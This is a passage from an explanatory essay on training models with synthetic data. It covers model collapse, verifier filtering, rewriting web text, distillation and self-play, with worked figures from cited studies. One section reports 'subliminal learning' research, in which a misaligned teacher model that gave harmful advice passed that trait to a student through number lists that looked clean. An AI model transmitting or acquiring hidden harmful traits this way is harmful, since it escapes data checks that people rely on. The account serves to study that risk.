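Under replacement, each generation adds the same amount of error to what came before, so the error after *n* generations is *n* times the first-generation error. Under accumulation, the new data in generation *i* makes up only 1/*i* of the training set, so its noise shifts the estimate 1/*i* as much and adds 1/*i*² as much squared error. The total, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the first-generation error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also considered a developer who discards the old data but each time generates a new dataset as large as the accumulated one. The table gives the error in each case as a multiple of the first-generation error.

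| Generations | Replacement | Replacement with growing datasets | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |
| Upper limit | none | none | 1.64 |

After ten generations, the error is 10 times the original if each generation's output replaces the earlier data, and 1.55 times if the output is added to it. Keeping the older data protects the model, while generating more text only slows the damage.

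The result assumes that the true relationship is linear, so the model can represent it perfectly. It also assumes that the inputs are independent and vary equally, that there are at least two more examples than inputs, and that each generation adds the same number of examples. The most important assumption is that the noise averages out to zero. If every generation erred in the same direction, for example by always leaving out rare cases, the errors would not cancel. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites later work by Barzilai and Shamir which found that accumulation, too, prevents collapse only under certain regularity conditions.

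Even in this favourable setting, the error never falls below its first value. Accumulating data stops performance from declining, but the synthetic data adds no information about the true weights. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that the final model may also do worse than one trained only on real data.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw much the same pattern when they trained small language models from scratch on 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written these stories, so the "real" data was also machine-made. The smallest model, with 9 million weights, began with a loss of 1.82. Under replacement, the loss rose to 2.39 in the fourth generation and 2.91 in the tenth, so the typical probability of the correct token fell from 16 to 5 percent. At a temperature of 0.3, the loss in the tenth generation was 9.85. Under accumulation at the normal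 temperature, the loss fell to 1.74 by the fourth generation. The later models also trained for more steps, so this small improvement doesn't show that the models' own stories taught them anything new.

Accumulation protected image models less well. The researchers trained a series of image generators on 200,000 photographs of faces. With accumulation, the error still rose, though far more slowly than with replacement. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but accessories disappeared and the last model almost never generated glasses unprompted. It could still reproduce glasses when the researchers gave it a photograph of someone wearing them.

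### Can a small synthetic share stop progress?

A bounded error is little comfort if more data no longer reduces it. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, studied what happens when a training set grows while a fixed share of it stays synthetic. They also used linear regression, but their synthetic labels come from weights that are wrong in a lasting way. For large training sets, they obtain

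test error ≈ σ²*d*/*n* + *p*²*c*²

Here *n* is the total number of examples, *p* is the synthetic share, and *c*² measures how far the synthetic labels systematically deviate from the real ones. The first term shrinks as the training set grows. The second doesn't depend on *n*, so it sets a floor that more data can't lower while the share and quality of the synthetic data stay the same.

How high the floor is matters as much as whether it exists. The following figures are in ten-thousandths and assume 100 inputs, a noise variance of 1 and a *c*² of 1, a value that Dohmatob and colleagues class as very low-quality synthetic data.

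| Training examples | All real | 1 percent synthetic | 10 percent synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 | 11 | 110 |
| 1 million | 1 | 2 | 101 |
| 10 million | 0.1 | 1.1 | 100 |

With 10 percent synthetic data, a hundred times as many examples reduce the error by only about a tenth. The error floor depends on the square of the synthetic share, so with 1 percent it is a hundred times lower, and a developer would hardly notice it before reaching a million examples. Dohmatob and colleagues say that as little as 1 percent can stop larger training sets from helping, and the survey *Context Collapse* (2026) puts the figure at 0.1 percent. In the formula, any fixed share eventually has this effect, but with a share this small the remaining error may be too low to matter.

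The two regression results don't contradict each other, because they assume different kinds of error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues assume that errors are scattered randomly around the truth, as when a model sometimes gets a date wrong. A later model that sees many examples can average these errors out. But if a model repeats a popular misconception on every page, more pages make the misconception look better supported, and *c*² stays above zero. Language models surely make both kinds of mistake. How strongly each result applies to them depends on the proportion of each, which neither paper measured in a frontier model.

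Experiments by Dohmatob and colleagues only partly support the formula. In small networks that learned to recognise handwritten digits, the gains from more data slowed and then stopped, as expected. The researchers also trained GPT-2 models on mixtures of existing children's stories and stories written by another GPT-2 model. Moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed the improvement from additional data, but the expected plateau did not appear. When they trained only on synthetic stories, larger models did better up to about 10 billion tokens, and smaller ones did better beyond about 30 billion. Making a model larger may therefore worsen the problem once there is a great deal of synthetic text.

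### Eight meanings of collapse

Part of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. Three concern average error on real data, and require either any increase, a catastrophic increase, or growth without limit. Four concern the range of outputs: variance goes to zero, rare cases disappear, distinct kinds of data vanish or blur together, or the model produces things that have no counterpart in the real data. The eighth is a change in how much a model gains from more data, the effect Dohmatob and colleagues studied.

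Whether a result counts as collapse can depend on the definition. Schaeffer and colleagues describe an experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues in which an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad's group called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser's group disagreed because the error had stopped rising. The error in the regression table, 1.55 times the original after ten generations, could also be classified either way.

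A definition can also make it easy to mistake the cause of a problem. Shumailov and colleagues proved that in the Gaussian loop, the expected distance from the original curve grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues show that this happens because the mean drifts away from its starting point. The variance also vanishes, but this adds only a limited amount to the distance.

They reply to Dohmatob and colleagues that a model can do worse than one trained entirely on real data without getting worse over time. When data accumulate through steady additions of model output, the real share shrinks towards zero, but the average error stays bounded. They also object that papers often leave out how long collapse would take. In the simple loop that copies frequencies, the expected number of generations until only one outcome remains is proportional to the number of samples times the *entropy*, a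 measure of how varied the original data are. They argue that with a quadrillion tokens of human text, people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse.

That estimate is reassuring about total collapse but not about rare cases. An item that makes up one part in *n* of the data has about a 37 percent chance of being absent from the next sample of size *n*, however large *n* is. A bigger dataset makes the items at risk rarer but doesn't remove the risk. Schaeffer and colleagues accept this. They expect that average error will not rise catastrophically or grow without limit, but that models will lose some rare material, and they leave open how much and how quickly. Two of them, Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo, also worked on the accumulation paper, so they are partly defending their own result, but their main factual premise, that developers do not delete their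 old data, is hard to dispute.

### How much real data is enough?

In the Gaussian loop, a small amount of real data keeps the expected variance from falling to zero. If one of the 100 points in every generation comes fresh from the original curve and the other 99 come from the latest model, the expected variance settles at about 66 percent of its original value. With ten fresh points, it settles at about 95 percent. If the real points are only a small part of the sample, this fraction depends almost entirely on their number *r* and is close to *r*/(*r* + ½), whether the sample has a hundred points or a million.

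This calculation also helps explain why papers on the subject seem to disagree. A loop that settles at 66 percent of its original variance has permanently lost a third of it, but has not collapsed if collapse means zero variance. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (June 2026) reviews experiments with *diffusion models*, which generate images by removing noise step by step. In some, a small proportion of synthetic data did considerable harm, while in others a mixture of real and synthetic data avoided collapse completely. The paper's own analysis isolates one of four sources of error, truncation of the diffusion process, and finds that it is enough to make the model drift from the real data.

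Other results from 2026 suggest that a small amount of real data is not enough when the data is complicated. In a test in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), the generated distribution stayed stable throughout when 90 percent of each generation's data was fresh. *Preventing Model Collapse* (September 2026) cites evidence that small fixed shares of real data do not stop collapse, and concludes that preventing collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied. A little real data helps more with a bell curve, where a few points give information about the whole shape, than with a library, where a few documents leave out most of the rare facts.

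Xie and Hu collect the practical advice from this research. They recommend keeping some human data in every round, limiting the synthetic share, and avoiding settings that cut out unlikely text. They also recommend recording the source of each synthetic text and returning to an earlier version of the model if its outputs become less varied. They suggest synthetic shares of 60 to 90 percent for low-risk creative tasks, 30 to 50 percent for models that follow instructions, and at most 10 percent for medical, legal or financial reasoning. These figures are better treated as rules of thumb than as measured limits, because the safe share depends on the task and the quality of the synthetic data.

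Most of these studies follow a single line of models, whereas developers may train on text from many companies' models. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) represents the models as a network in which an arrow runs from each model to every model that trains on its output. A model collapses if a path of arrows leads to it from an unstable source, even through several other models. A model that trains only on the output of a stable model does not collapse, even with no human text in its training data. A company that is careful with its own models' output could therefore still have a model collapse because of text from another company's model.

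Developers often cannot tell which texts are synthetic. In *Learning by Surprise*, Gambetta and colleagues propose keeping the texts that the model finds hardest to predict, whether a human or a model wrote them. This helps preserve rare material, which models predict badly. In their experiments, the method did at least as well as mixing in human text. But nonsense is also hard to predict. The late generations in the *Nature* experiment produced sentences that the original model would never have written, and a filter that selected only for surprise would keep the coloured jackrabbits because it doesn't check whether a text is correct.

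### What this means for developers

A laboratory that keeps its old data and filters its new data is much better off than one in the pure loop. Suppose it has 15 trillion tokens of older human text and adds 5 trillion tokens from recent web pages. If 35 percent of the new text is synthetic, matching the share of newly published websites that Dolezal and colleagues classed as AI-generated or AI-assisted, synthetic text makes up just under 9 percent of the whole. If a detector removes four fifths of the synthetic text, the share falls to about 2 percent. The floor in Dohmatob and colleagues' formula depends on the square of this share, so even this imperfect filter lowers it more than twentyfold.

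The protection is weakest for recent events, which the old text doesn't cover. Before filtering, the synthetic share of text on these subjects is the full 35 percent. Rare recent facts are most at risk because few human pages mention them. Shumailov and colleagues expected a first-mover advantage for companies that gathered their text before machine-written pages became common. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the leading laboratories already have such collections.

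The greater danger to the pace of progress is therefore that each new batch of web text will help less than one would expect from its size, rather than that models will get steadily worse. Adding unfiltered synthetic text makes a dataset larger but cannot make up the difference, because the text contains no information that the model generating it lacked, and it brings in that model's errors.

None of these experiments shows collapse in a frontier model. The largest language model in the experiments of Shumailov, Gerstgrasser, Dohmatob and their colleagues had 204 million weights, and most of the experiments ran for ten generations or fewer. Outsiders also cannot easily trace a weakness in a commercial model to synthetic data, since the leading companies seldom publish what they train on. The University of Copenhagen's finding that newer models give somewhat more diverse answers is indirect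 evidence against a steady loss of variety. But a model could do well on the 155 topics in that study, and on most benchmarks, while losing thousands of obscure facts. To detect that loss, researchers would have to test successive models on the same rare facts.

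## Training on selected model output: synthetic data and distillation

A model's unfiltered output contains no information that the model lacked, but selecting from that output can add some. Suppose a model writes 1,000 proofs, a proof-checking program rejects 700, and a developer trains the next model on the remaining 300. The first model could not tell which of its proofs were sound, so the checker supplied that information. The checker is a *verifier*, which is any test, program, model or person that accepts or rejects a model's output before another model learns from it. Each verdict carries at most one bit of information, far less than a proof does, but enough verdicts can turn a dataset that would harm the next model into a useful one.

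### What a filter adds

Let *p* be the share of a model's outputs that are correct. The verifier accepts a share *t* of the correct outputs and a share *f* of the incorrect ones. Of all outputs, *pt* are then correct and accepted, and (1 − *p*)*f* are incorrect and accepted, so

correct share after filtering = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The table shows the result for a model that is right 30 percent of the time and a verifier that accepts 90 percent of correct outputs.

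| Incorrect outputs accepted (*f*) | Share of all outputs kept | Correct share after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 34 percent | 79 percent |
| 30 percent | 48 percent | 56 percent |
| 50 percent | 62 percent | 44 percent |
| 90 percent | 90 percent | 30 percent |

Only the ratio of *t* to *f* affects the correct share. In the first row, the verifier is nine times as likely to accept a correct output as an incorrect one, so the odds of being correct rise ninefold, from 3:7 to 27:7. In the last row, the two rates are equal, so the filter discards a tenth of the data without changing the correct share. A second verifier with the first row's rates would raise the correct share to 97 percent, but only if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. It would add little if both accepted the same wrong answers.

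The formula also leaves out which problems the correct outputs solve. A model that solves mostly easy problems will add mostly easy problems to the next training set, however reliable the verifier is.

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) showed in *Beyond Model Collapse* that a model can generate correct answers that it cannot reliably pick out itself. They trained a transformer on 200,000 examples to calculate the eigenvalues of five-by-five matrices, and counted an answer as correct if it was within 1 percent. When the model gave a single answer for each matrix, it was correct for 20.2 percent of them. When it generated 50 candidates for each matrix, at least one was correct for 60.4 percent of them, but the candidate to which the model assigned the highest probability was correct for only 19.2 percent.

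They then trained new transformers on as many as 10 million examples labelled by the first model. Without a verifier, the new models did worse than the first, even though they had up to 50 times as much data. A perfect verifier nearly doubled accuracy. With the largest dataset, the new models matched the first even when the verifier accepted every correct answer and about half of the incorrect ones.

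### How good the verifier has to be

Feng and colleagues also proved a theorem about the simplest case, in which a model learns to sort items into two classes from an unlimited supply of filtered synthetic labels. The new model reaches perfect accuracy if more than half of the labels are correct after filtering, and zero accuracy if fewer than half are, because it then learns the opposite of the truth. In this case, the first two verifiers in the table above would produce a model that is always right, and the last two would produce one that is always wrong.

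This abrupt switch depends on having only two classes and unlimited data. With more classes, the wrong answers may be split among several options, so the correct answer could win without a majority. In simulations with limited data, performance changed gradually, and one weak verifier gave its best result at around 10,000 examples, after which more data made the model worse.

Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Collapse*, asked how little outside help a model needs to keep improving on a fixed set of questions. In each round of their method, the model tries every question several times and a perfect verifier keeps the correct answers. The questions it fails go to an outside source, such as human annotators. Only a share β of the outside answers has to be correct, and nobody has to mark which ones. The next model trains on the verified answers and the outside answers together.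 Amin and colleagues prove that the model's error rate on these questions can fall below any chosen level, and that the number of rounds needed is roughly proportional to 1/β. To get the error rate below 1 percent, their formula gives 74 rounds if a tenth of the outside answers are correct and 731 if a hundredth are.

The proof assumes that each model reproduces its training data perfectly and that the outside source stays equally accurate on the remaining questions, which are the hard ones. Amin and colleagues doubt that human annotators who can answer the easiest tenth of the questions could then answer a tenth of the rest, though the annotators might manage it by correcting the improved model's drafts. The guarantee also doesn't cover new questions.

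The experiments did test new questions, using Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and MBPP is a set of short programming tasks.

| Training | GSM8K, percent correct | MBPP, percent correct |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 21.9 | 27.4 |
| Human-written solutions, one round | 36.9 | 25.8 |
| Own output unfiltered, five rounds | 15.3 | 19.4 |
| Own correct output only, five rounds | 37.1 | 32.0 |
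| Own correct output and outside answers, five rounds | 44.6 | 32.8 |

On GSM8K, the model learned as much from its own correct solutions as from solutions written by people. Its score rose further when Amin and colleagues added answers from the original Gemma model, which got extra attempts at the questions the trained model had failed. The additional information came from the answer key used to separate correct attempts from incorrect ones, not from a better teacher. On MBPP, which had only 374 training problems, the added answers made almost no difference.

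Most verifiers have no answer key, and their mistakes matter more with every round. The filtering formula holds *f* constant, but *f* would rise, because once a model has learned to avoid the errors its verifier catches, most of its remaining errors are ones the verifier accepts.

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the long-run effect of repeatedly training a linear regression model on filtered synthetic data. The verifier has an imperfect estimate of the true weights and rejects any example too far from what this estimate predicts. A single round of filtering can improve the model, because it removes many random errors and adds only a little of the verifier's bias. Over many rounds, the model moves closer to the verifier's estimate, and it converges to that estimate exactly if each round's dataset is larger than the last and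 the size grows without limit. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but does not change the estimate the model converges to.

An invented example with one weight shows why early gains can reverse. The true value is 0, the verifier's estimate is 1, and the first model's estimate is −3. Each round removes a fifth of the distance between the model's estimate and the verifier's. The model's estimate is about −1.05 after three rounds and −0.05 after six. It then passes the true value, reaching 0.57 after ten rounds and 0.95 after twenty, which is still more accurate than −3. But if the first model's estimate had been −0.5, the same verifier would eventually have made it less accurate, because the estimate would still have moved toward 1.

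Yi and colleagues found the same pattern in a generator of handwritten digits. They trained it on only 500 real images, then retrained it 40 times on the tenth of its own images that a second network, the verifier, judged most realistic. The statistical distance between its images and real ones fell to 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. The verifier had learned from those 60,000 images, so it passed on knowledge from data the generator never saw. With verifiers trained on fewer images, the gains stopped earlier or turned into losses.

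A more capable model is not always a better verifier. Feng and colleagues had Llama 2 write summaries of news articles and tried several ways of choosing which to train on. Llama 3 wrote better summaries, but training on the ones it selected worked about as well as training on a random selection. Llama 2's own selections worked better, perhaps because it tended to select examples that were easy for it to learn from. The best selections came from comparing the summaries with human-written ones. Training on the eighth of Llama 2's summaries that ranked highest in this comparison worked better than training on the whole human-written set.

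### Rewriting the web

Most web text has no answer to check, so developers instead use models to rewrite documents that people wrote, so that the facts come from the human source and the model changes only how they are presented. Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA report in *Nemotron-CC* that the strictest quality filters discard about 90 percent of web data, which leaves too little for training runs of 15 trillion tokens. They say rewriting can recover some of the discarded text and restate the good text in new words, which helps a model learn the facts in it.

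In another method, a model writes new textbook chapters from a list of topics. The facts also come from the model, so its errors and omissions enter the training set, as they do with unfiltered output.

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods by training more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion weights on up to 200 billion tokens. A 7-billion-weight model from Mistral produced the synthetic text by rewriting web pages, either in the style of a good encyclopedia or as questions and answers, and by writing textbook chapters from keywords. Kang and colleagues mixed each kind with unfiltered web text and measured the models' loss on 15 collections of human-written English.

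| Training text | Result compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| All rewritten | No faster, and worse for larger models |
| One third rewritten | Same loss 5 to 10 times faster with large amounts of data |
| All textbooks | Clearly worse |
| Two thirds textbooks | Worse |
| One third textbooks | Better after about 20 billion tokens |

In a finer search, the best share of rewritten text settled at around 30 percent. The best share of textbook text was often below 5 percent in small runs and rose with scale. Kang and colleagues conclude that training on rewritten text showed no sign of model collapse, while training on textbook text showed some of the patterns that collapse research predicts. They tested only one generation, so their results don't rule out damage that builds up over several generations.

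The speed-up of 5 to 10 times would be smaller for a real developer, because Kang and colleagues compared the mixtures with unfiltered web text. Rewriting cleans up messy pages, and a developer who already filters its text has some of that benefit.

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), mostly at Hugging Face, used a harder baseline in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*: DCLM, the best filtered web collection. They trained models with 1.2 billion weights on 21 billion tokens, half rewritten and half original, and averaged the scores on 12 benchmarks. DCLM scored 13.8. Turning documents into mathematics problems with worked solutions scored 15.3, tables 14.8, question-and-answer pages 14.5 and tutorials 14.3. Of eight rewriting styles from earlier research, only one clearly beat DCLM, and plain paraphrase in the style of Wikipedia scored only 13.1. The source text scored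 11.8 before rewriting, so good rewriting improved it a great deal but only modestly beat the best text already available.

The most important result for the pace of progress is that, in most of these tests, using a larger model to rewrite text stopped helping at a fairly small size. In Kang and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights produced better training text than the version with 3 billion, but the version with 70 billion was no better, and for encyclopedia-style text it was worse. Niklaus and colleagues found that the benefit levelled off at only 1 billion weights. When they also trained a larger model, with 6.2 billion weights, on the rewritten text, it scored 14.4 with a rewriter of 270 million weights, 16.9 with 1 billion, 17.1 with 12 billion, and 16.7 with 27 billion. Using a rewriter with 4 billion weights did help when a complicated prompt asked it to plan before rewriting.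 *BeyondWeb* (2025), a study by the data company DatologyAI, likewise reports that a rewriter's quality does not predict the quality of its text.

A feedback loop needs better models to produce better training data, which then produces still better models. In simple rewriting, models above a modest size don't produce better data as they get larger. Rewriting still helps, but a developer gets most of the gain only once. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a 5- to 10-fold speed-up equals about one and a half to two years of ordinary progress.

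Developers already use the method on a very large scale. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewritten web text commonly contributes tens of billions to trillions of tokens to pretraining. According to DatologyAI's *Eating the Rainbow*, the company combined more than 10 trillion synthetic tokens with 10 trillion web tokens for Arcee AI's Trinity models. A synthetic share of half is well above the 30 percent that worked best for Kang and colleagues. Such a share might work if the synthetic text comes from varied methods, which *BeyondWeb* found necessary for training runs of trillions of tokens to keep benefiting. But DatologyAI sells this service, so its account is not an independent test.

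### Is most algorithmic progress really data progress?

Forecasters often divide AI progress into growth in compute and everything else, which they call algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says this name is probably a bit of a misnomer, because the category also includes better data. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, goes further and argues that better data accounts for a large part of it. In his experience, few recent algorithmic changes have had a massive impact. He names one major exception, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers together with an intermediate training stage, and notes that both depend on their datasets. He considers other changes, such as new optimizers and ways of dividing work inside the network, minor in comparison.

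If he is right, progress may run out sooner than the word "algorithmic" suggests. Developers can keep using a better algorithm on new data, but they can select the best pages from the web only a limited number of times. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, a forum post that introduces the essay, predicts slower progress once new text runs out between 2028 and 2031. Its writer has since admitted misreading a paper on how much data had contributed to progress.

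A small experiment supports Millidge's claim for pretraining. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, describes models trained on combinations of public datasets and public training methods from 2019 to 2025. At the largest budget, the 2025 data reduced the compute needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 12.0, and the 2025 methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Because the two gains overlapped, the combined gain was about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year, rather than the 44-fold that multiplying them would give.

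The experiment doesn't settle the larger claim, mostly because its runs used millions of times less compute than a frontier run, and better algorithms seem to help small runs less. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* itself argues that many new methods were valuable mainly because they made very large runs possible, by preventing failures that don't occur in small ones. Large models also have spare capacity for mediocre text, so they may gain less from careful selection.

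Another objection is that synthetic data doesn't fit on either side of the division between methods and data. A better prompt for rewriting web pages is a method, but it helps by producing better training data. If it counts as data progress, then data progress is not limited by the stock of human text in the way that filtering is. The experiment did not test synthetic data, and most of its datasets were selections from Common Crawl, so its results can't show how much synthetic data loosens that limit. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt added that automated researchers could be good at choosing data, because they can train small models on different selections and compare the results. If so, progress that comes mainly from data could speed up for a while, even if the stock of text is finite.

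### Distillation

With rewriting, a small model is as useful as a large one. *Distillation* depends much more on the stronger model, because it trains one model, the *student*, to imitate the outputs of another, the *teacher*. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean made the method widely known in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). For language models, it works as follows:

1. A developer trains a teacher, or gets access to an existing one.
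2. The developer collects prompts that cover what the student should learn.
3. The teacher answers them. The developer records the text and, if possible, the probability that the teacher gave to each possible next token.
4. A verifier may remove bad answers.
5. The student trains on what is left.

Full probabilities teach more than text alone. After "She put the kettle on the", a web page contains a single next word, such as "stove". A teacher might give 70 percent to "stove", 20 percent to "hob" and 10 percent to "counter", which tells the student that all three make sense and how common each is. The student's loss on that token is

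loss = −(0.7 ln *s*₁ + 0.2 ln *s*₂ + 0.1 ln *s*₃)

where *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃ are the student's own probabilities for the three words. A student that gives each a third has a loss of 1.10. The lowest possible loss is 0.80, which it reaches by matching the teacher exactly.

Hinton and colleagues showed how much a student network can learn from these probabilities. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and used it to teach a smaller one, but removed every image of a 3 from the student's training set. The student still learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits. After the researchers corrected its tendency to predict "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test set.

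Distillation can save compute when the teacher already exists or will teach many students. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge and colleagues at Apple trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights and fitted a formula that predicts a student's loss from its size, the amount of data, and the teacher's loss. They found that with such a teacher, distillation beats ordinary training up to an amount of compute that grows with the student's size. With enough data and compute, ordinary training does at least as well. If a developer has to train a teacher for just one student, it usually does better to use the compute to train the student directly. A better teacher helps only up to a point, and one far stronger than the student can produce a worse student than a moderately strong one.

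A student's loss is lowest when it copies the teacher exactly, so imitation alone does not train it to surpass the teacher. A student can still do so if a verifier removes the teacher's mistakes, as in Amin and colleagues' experiments, or if random mistakes cancel out. For example, if a teacher is right 70 percent of the time on every question and its errors are independent, the majority of 15 answers is right 95 percent of the time, and a student can learn to give the majority answer in one attempt. Majority voting does not remove an error that the teacher repeats in every answer.

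The student may also have abilities that its teacher lacks. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on answers from a model at about the level of GPT-2. GPT-4 outperformed its teacher. It came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks with a training method that let its answers differ from the teacher's when it assigned them high probability. Most of GPT-4's ability came from its pretraining, and the teacher's answers mainly indicated which task to perform.

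### Traits that pass through the data

Distillation can also transfer traits that are not visible in the training data. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) named this *subliminal learning*. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. A program removed every answer that contained anything other than numbers. They then trained an ordinary copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the lists and asked it for its favourite animal. It chose the owl more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent before training.

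Harmful traits passed to the student in the same way. One teacher gave harmful advice, a known side effect of training on insecure code. Its number lists looked harmless, and the researchers also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave harmful answers to nearly 10 percent of ordinary questions.

The transfer mostly failed when the teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues explain this with a theorem about small training steps. The training that gave the teacher its trait changed its weights slightly, which affects all its outputs, including the numbers. A student that starts from the same weights as the teacher did and learns to reproduce those numbers moves its own weights in a similar direction, so it picks up part of the trait.

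Verifying each answer cannot stop this, because every answer may be correct. The risk is greatest for a company that trains successive models from the same starting point, since a flaw in one could pass to the next through data that looks clean. A company that distills a competitor's model is mostly safe from this effect, although its student can still learn explicit falsehoods in the teacher's output.

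### Who gains most from copying

The best model in the world has no stronger model to imitate, so distillation should help followers more than leaders. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published results from training Qwen-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, in two ways. The first version learned by attempting problems and being rewarded for correct answers. It scored 47.0 percent on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. The second learned from about 800,000 selected examples, most of them reasoning written with the help of DeepSeek's much larger R1 model. It scored 72.6 percent, not far below R1's own 79.8 percent. Learning from R1's output gave the smaller model most of what R1 had gained, without having to discover it again.

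A broader test is whether the lag between the frontier and its followers shrinks. If the lag stays constant, followers are advancing as fast as the frontier. If it falls from 12 months to 9 over a year, followers have covered 15 months of frontier progress in 12, so they moved 1.25 times as fast. They cannot keep this up indefinitely by copying, because once they catch up there is nothing ahead of them to copy.

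Epoch AI has estimated how far *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download, lag behind the best closed models. In 2024, it estimated a lag of about a year. In October 2025, it used the capability index and found an average lag of about three months. Because the methods differ, comparing the two estimates doesn't reliably measure how fast followers caught up. But both show that followers reach a given level soon after the leaders do.

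*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that the training compute needed to reach an existing level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. Scher looked at models from 2023 to 2025 that reached an existing level with less compute than any model before them. The usual figure, from earlier research by Ho and colleagues, is a factor of 3. If a leader's model took 100 units of compute, a follower matching it a year later would need about 33 units at the usual rate, or about 2 to 6 at Scher's.

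These estimates fit the claim that copying speeds up followers more than it advances the frontier. Scher's measure counts only the compute that went into the follower's own model. If that model learned from a stronger one, the measure leaves out the compute used to train the stronger model, so capability gained by copying looks like greater efficiency. A leader can't reduce compute in the same way to build something that nobody has built before.

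But Scher called his analysis quick and possibly mistaken, and the two rates are not directly comparable. The factor of 3 covers pretraining from 2012 to 2023, while Scher's range also includes post-training and relies on benchmark scores. Followers could have raised their scores by training for the benchmarks. Some of the difference between the rates may also come from better data or a real increase in the pace of algorithmic progress.

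A short lag could also have other causes. Followers read the same published research, hire people from leading companies, and buy similar chips. Knowing that a method works saves them from trying many that don't. Some open-weight developers have enough money and compute to make much of the progress themselves. The measured lag also depends on when companies choose to publish, so it shrinks if a leader holds back its best model. To isolate the effect of copying, researchers would need to know which models were trained on a competitor's outputs, but developers rarely disclose this.

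Leaders can distill their own largest models into smaller ones that need less compute to run, which frees compute for research. They can also use a strong model as a verifier, although Feng and colleagues' results with Llama 3 show that strength alone doesn't make a model good at verifying. To advance the frontier, a leader needs correct answers that no existing model gives reliably. It can get some by having its model attempt hard problems many times and checking the results.

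## Learning from a system's own attempts: reinforcement learning and self-play

A developer who has a model attempt problems and trains it on the correct results can do the same again with the improved model. *Reinforcement learning* is learning by trial and error of this kind, and it runs as a loop:

1. The system attempts a task.
2. A verifier scores the attempt. The score is the *reward*.
3. The training program changes the weights so that attempts like the successful ones become likelier.
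4. The changed system tries again.

A model learns less and less from a fixed dataset as it gets stronger. In reinforcement learning and self-play, the latest version of the system produces the attempts, so they improve as it does, and it learns from the mistakes it still makes. Scoring the attempts also adds information from outside the model, as it does when a developer filters a batch of synthetic data once. How much a system can improve this way depends on the quality of the score and on the supply of tasks that the system solves sometimes but not always.

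### Board games

In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Its developers had first trained a network on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, until it could predict the human move 57 percent of the time. Then they improved it through *self-play*, in which a program plays against versions of itself. Because of the training on human games, self-play started with sensible moves instead of random ones.

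A year later, AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games. Before each move, it used its network to guide a search through possible continuations, which usually found a better move than the network alone would have chosen. After each game, the training program adjusted the network to predict the winner and the moves the search had preferred, so the next search had a better network to guide it.

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, starting from random moves, and at first it played worse than a similar network trained on human games. It overtook that network within a day, although it remained worse at predicting human moves. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. AlphaZero later used much the same method for chess, the Japanese game shogi and Go. It passed the leading chess engine after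 four hours, with thousands of Google's specialised AI chips generating the games. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, credit AlphaZero with new strategies that changed how people play chess and Go. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning.

Self-play works so well in these games because a program can apply the rules almost instantly and without error to determine who has won. And winning under the rules is exactly what the developers want, so the player can't earn the reward by doing something else. The opponent is also always at the right level because it improves along with the player.

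Even under these conditions, progress slowed. AlphaGo Zero's playing strength, measured by its results against other programs, rose steeply on the first day and then more and more slowly.

### The same loop for language models

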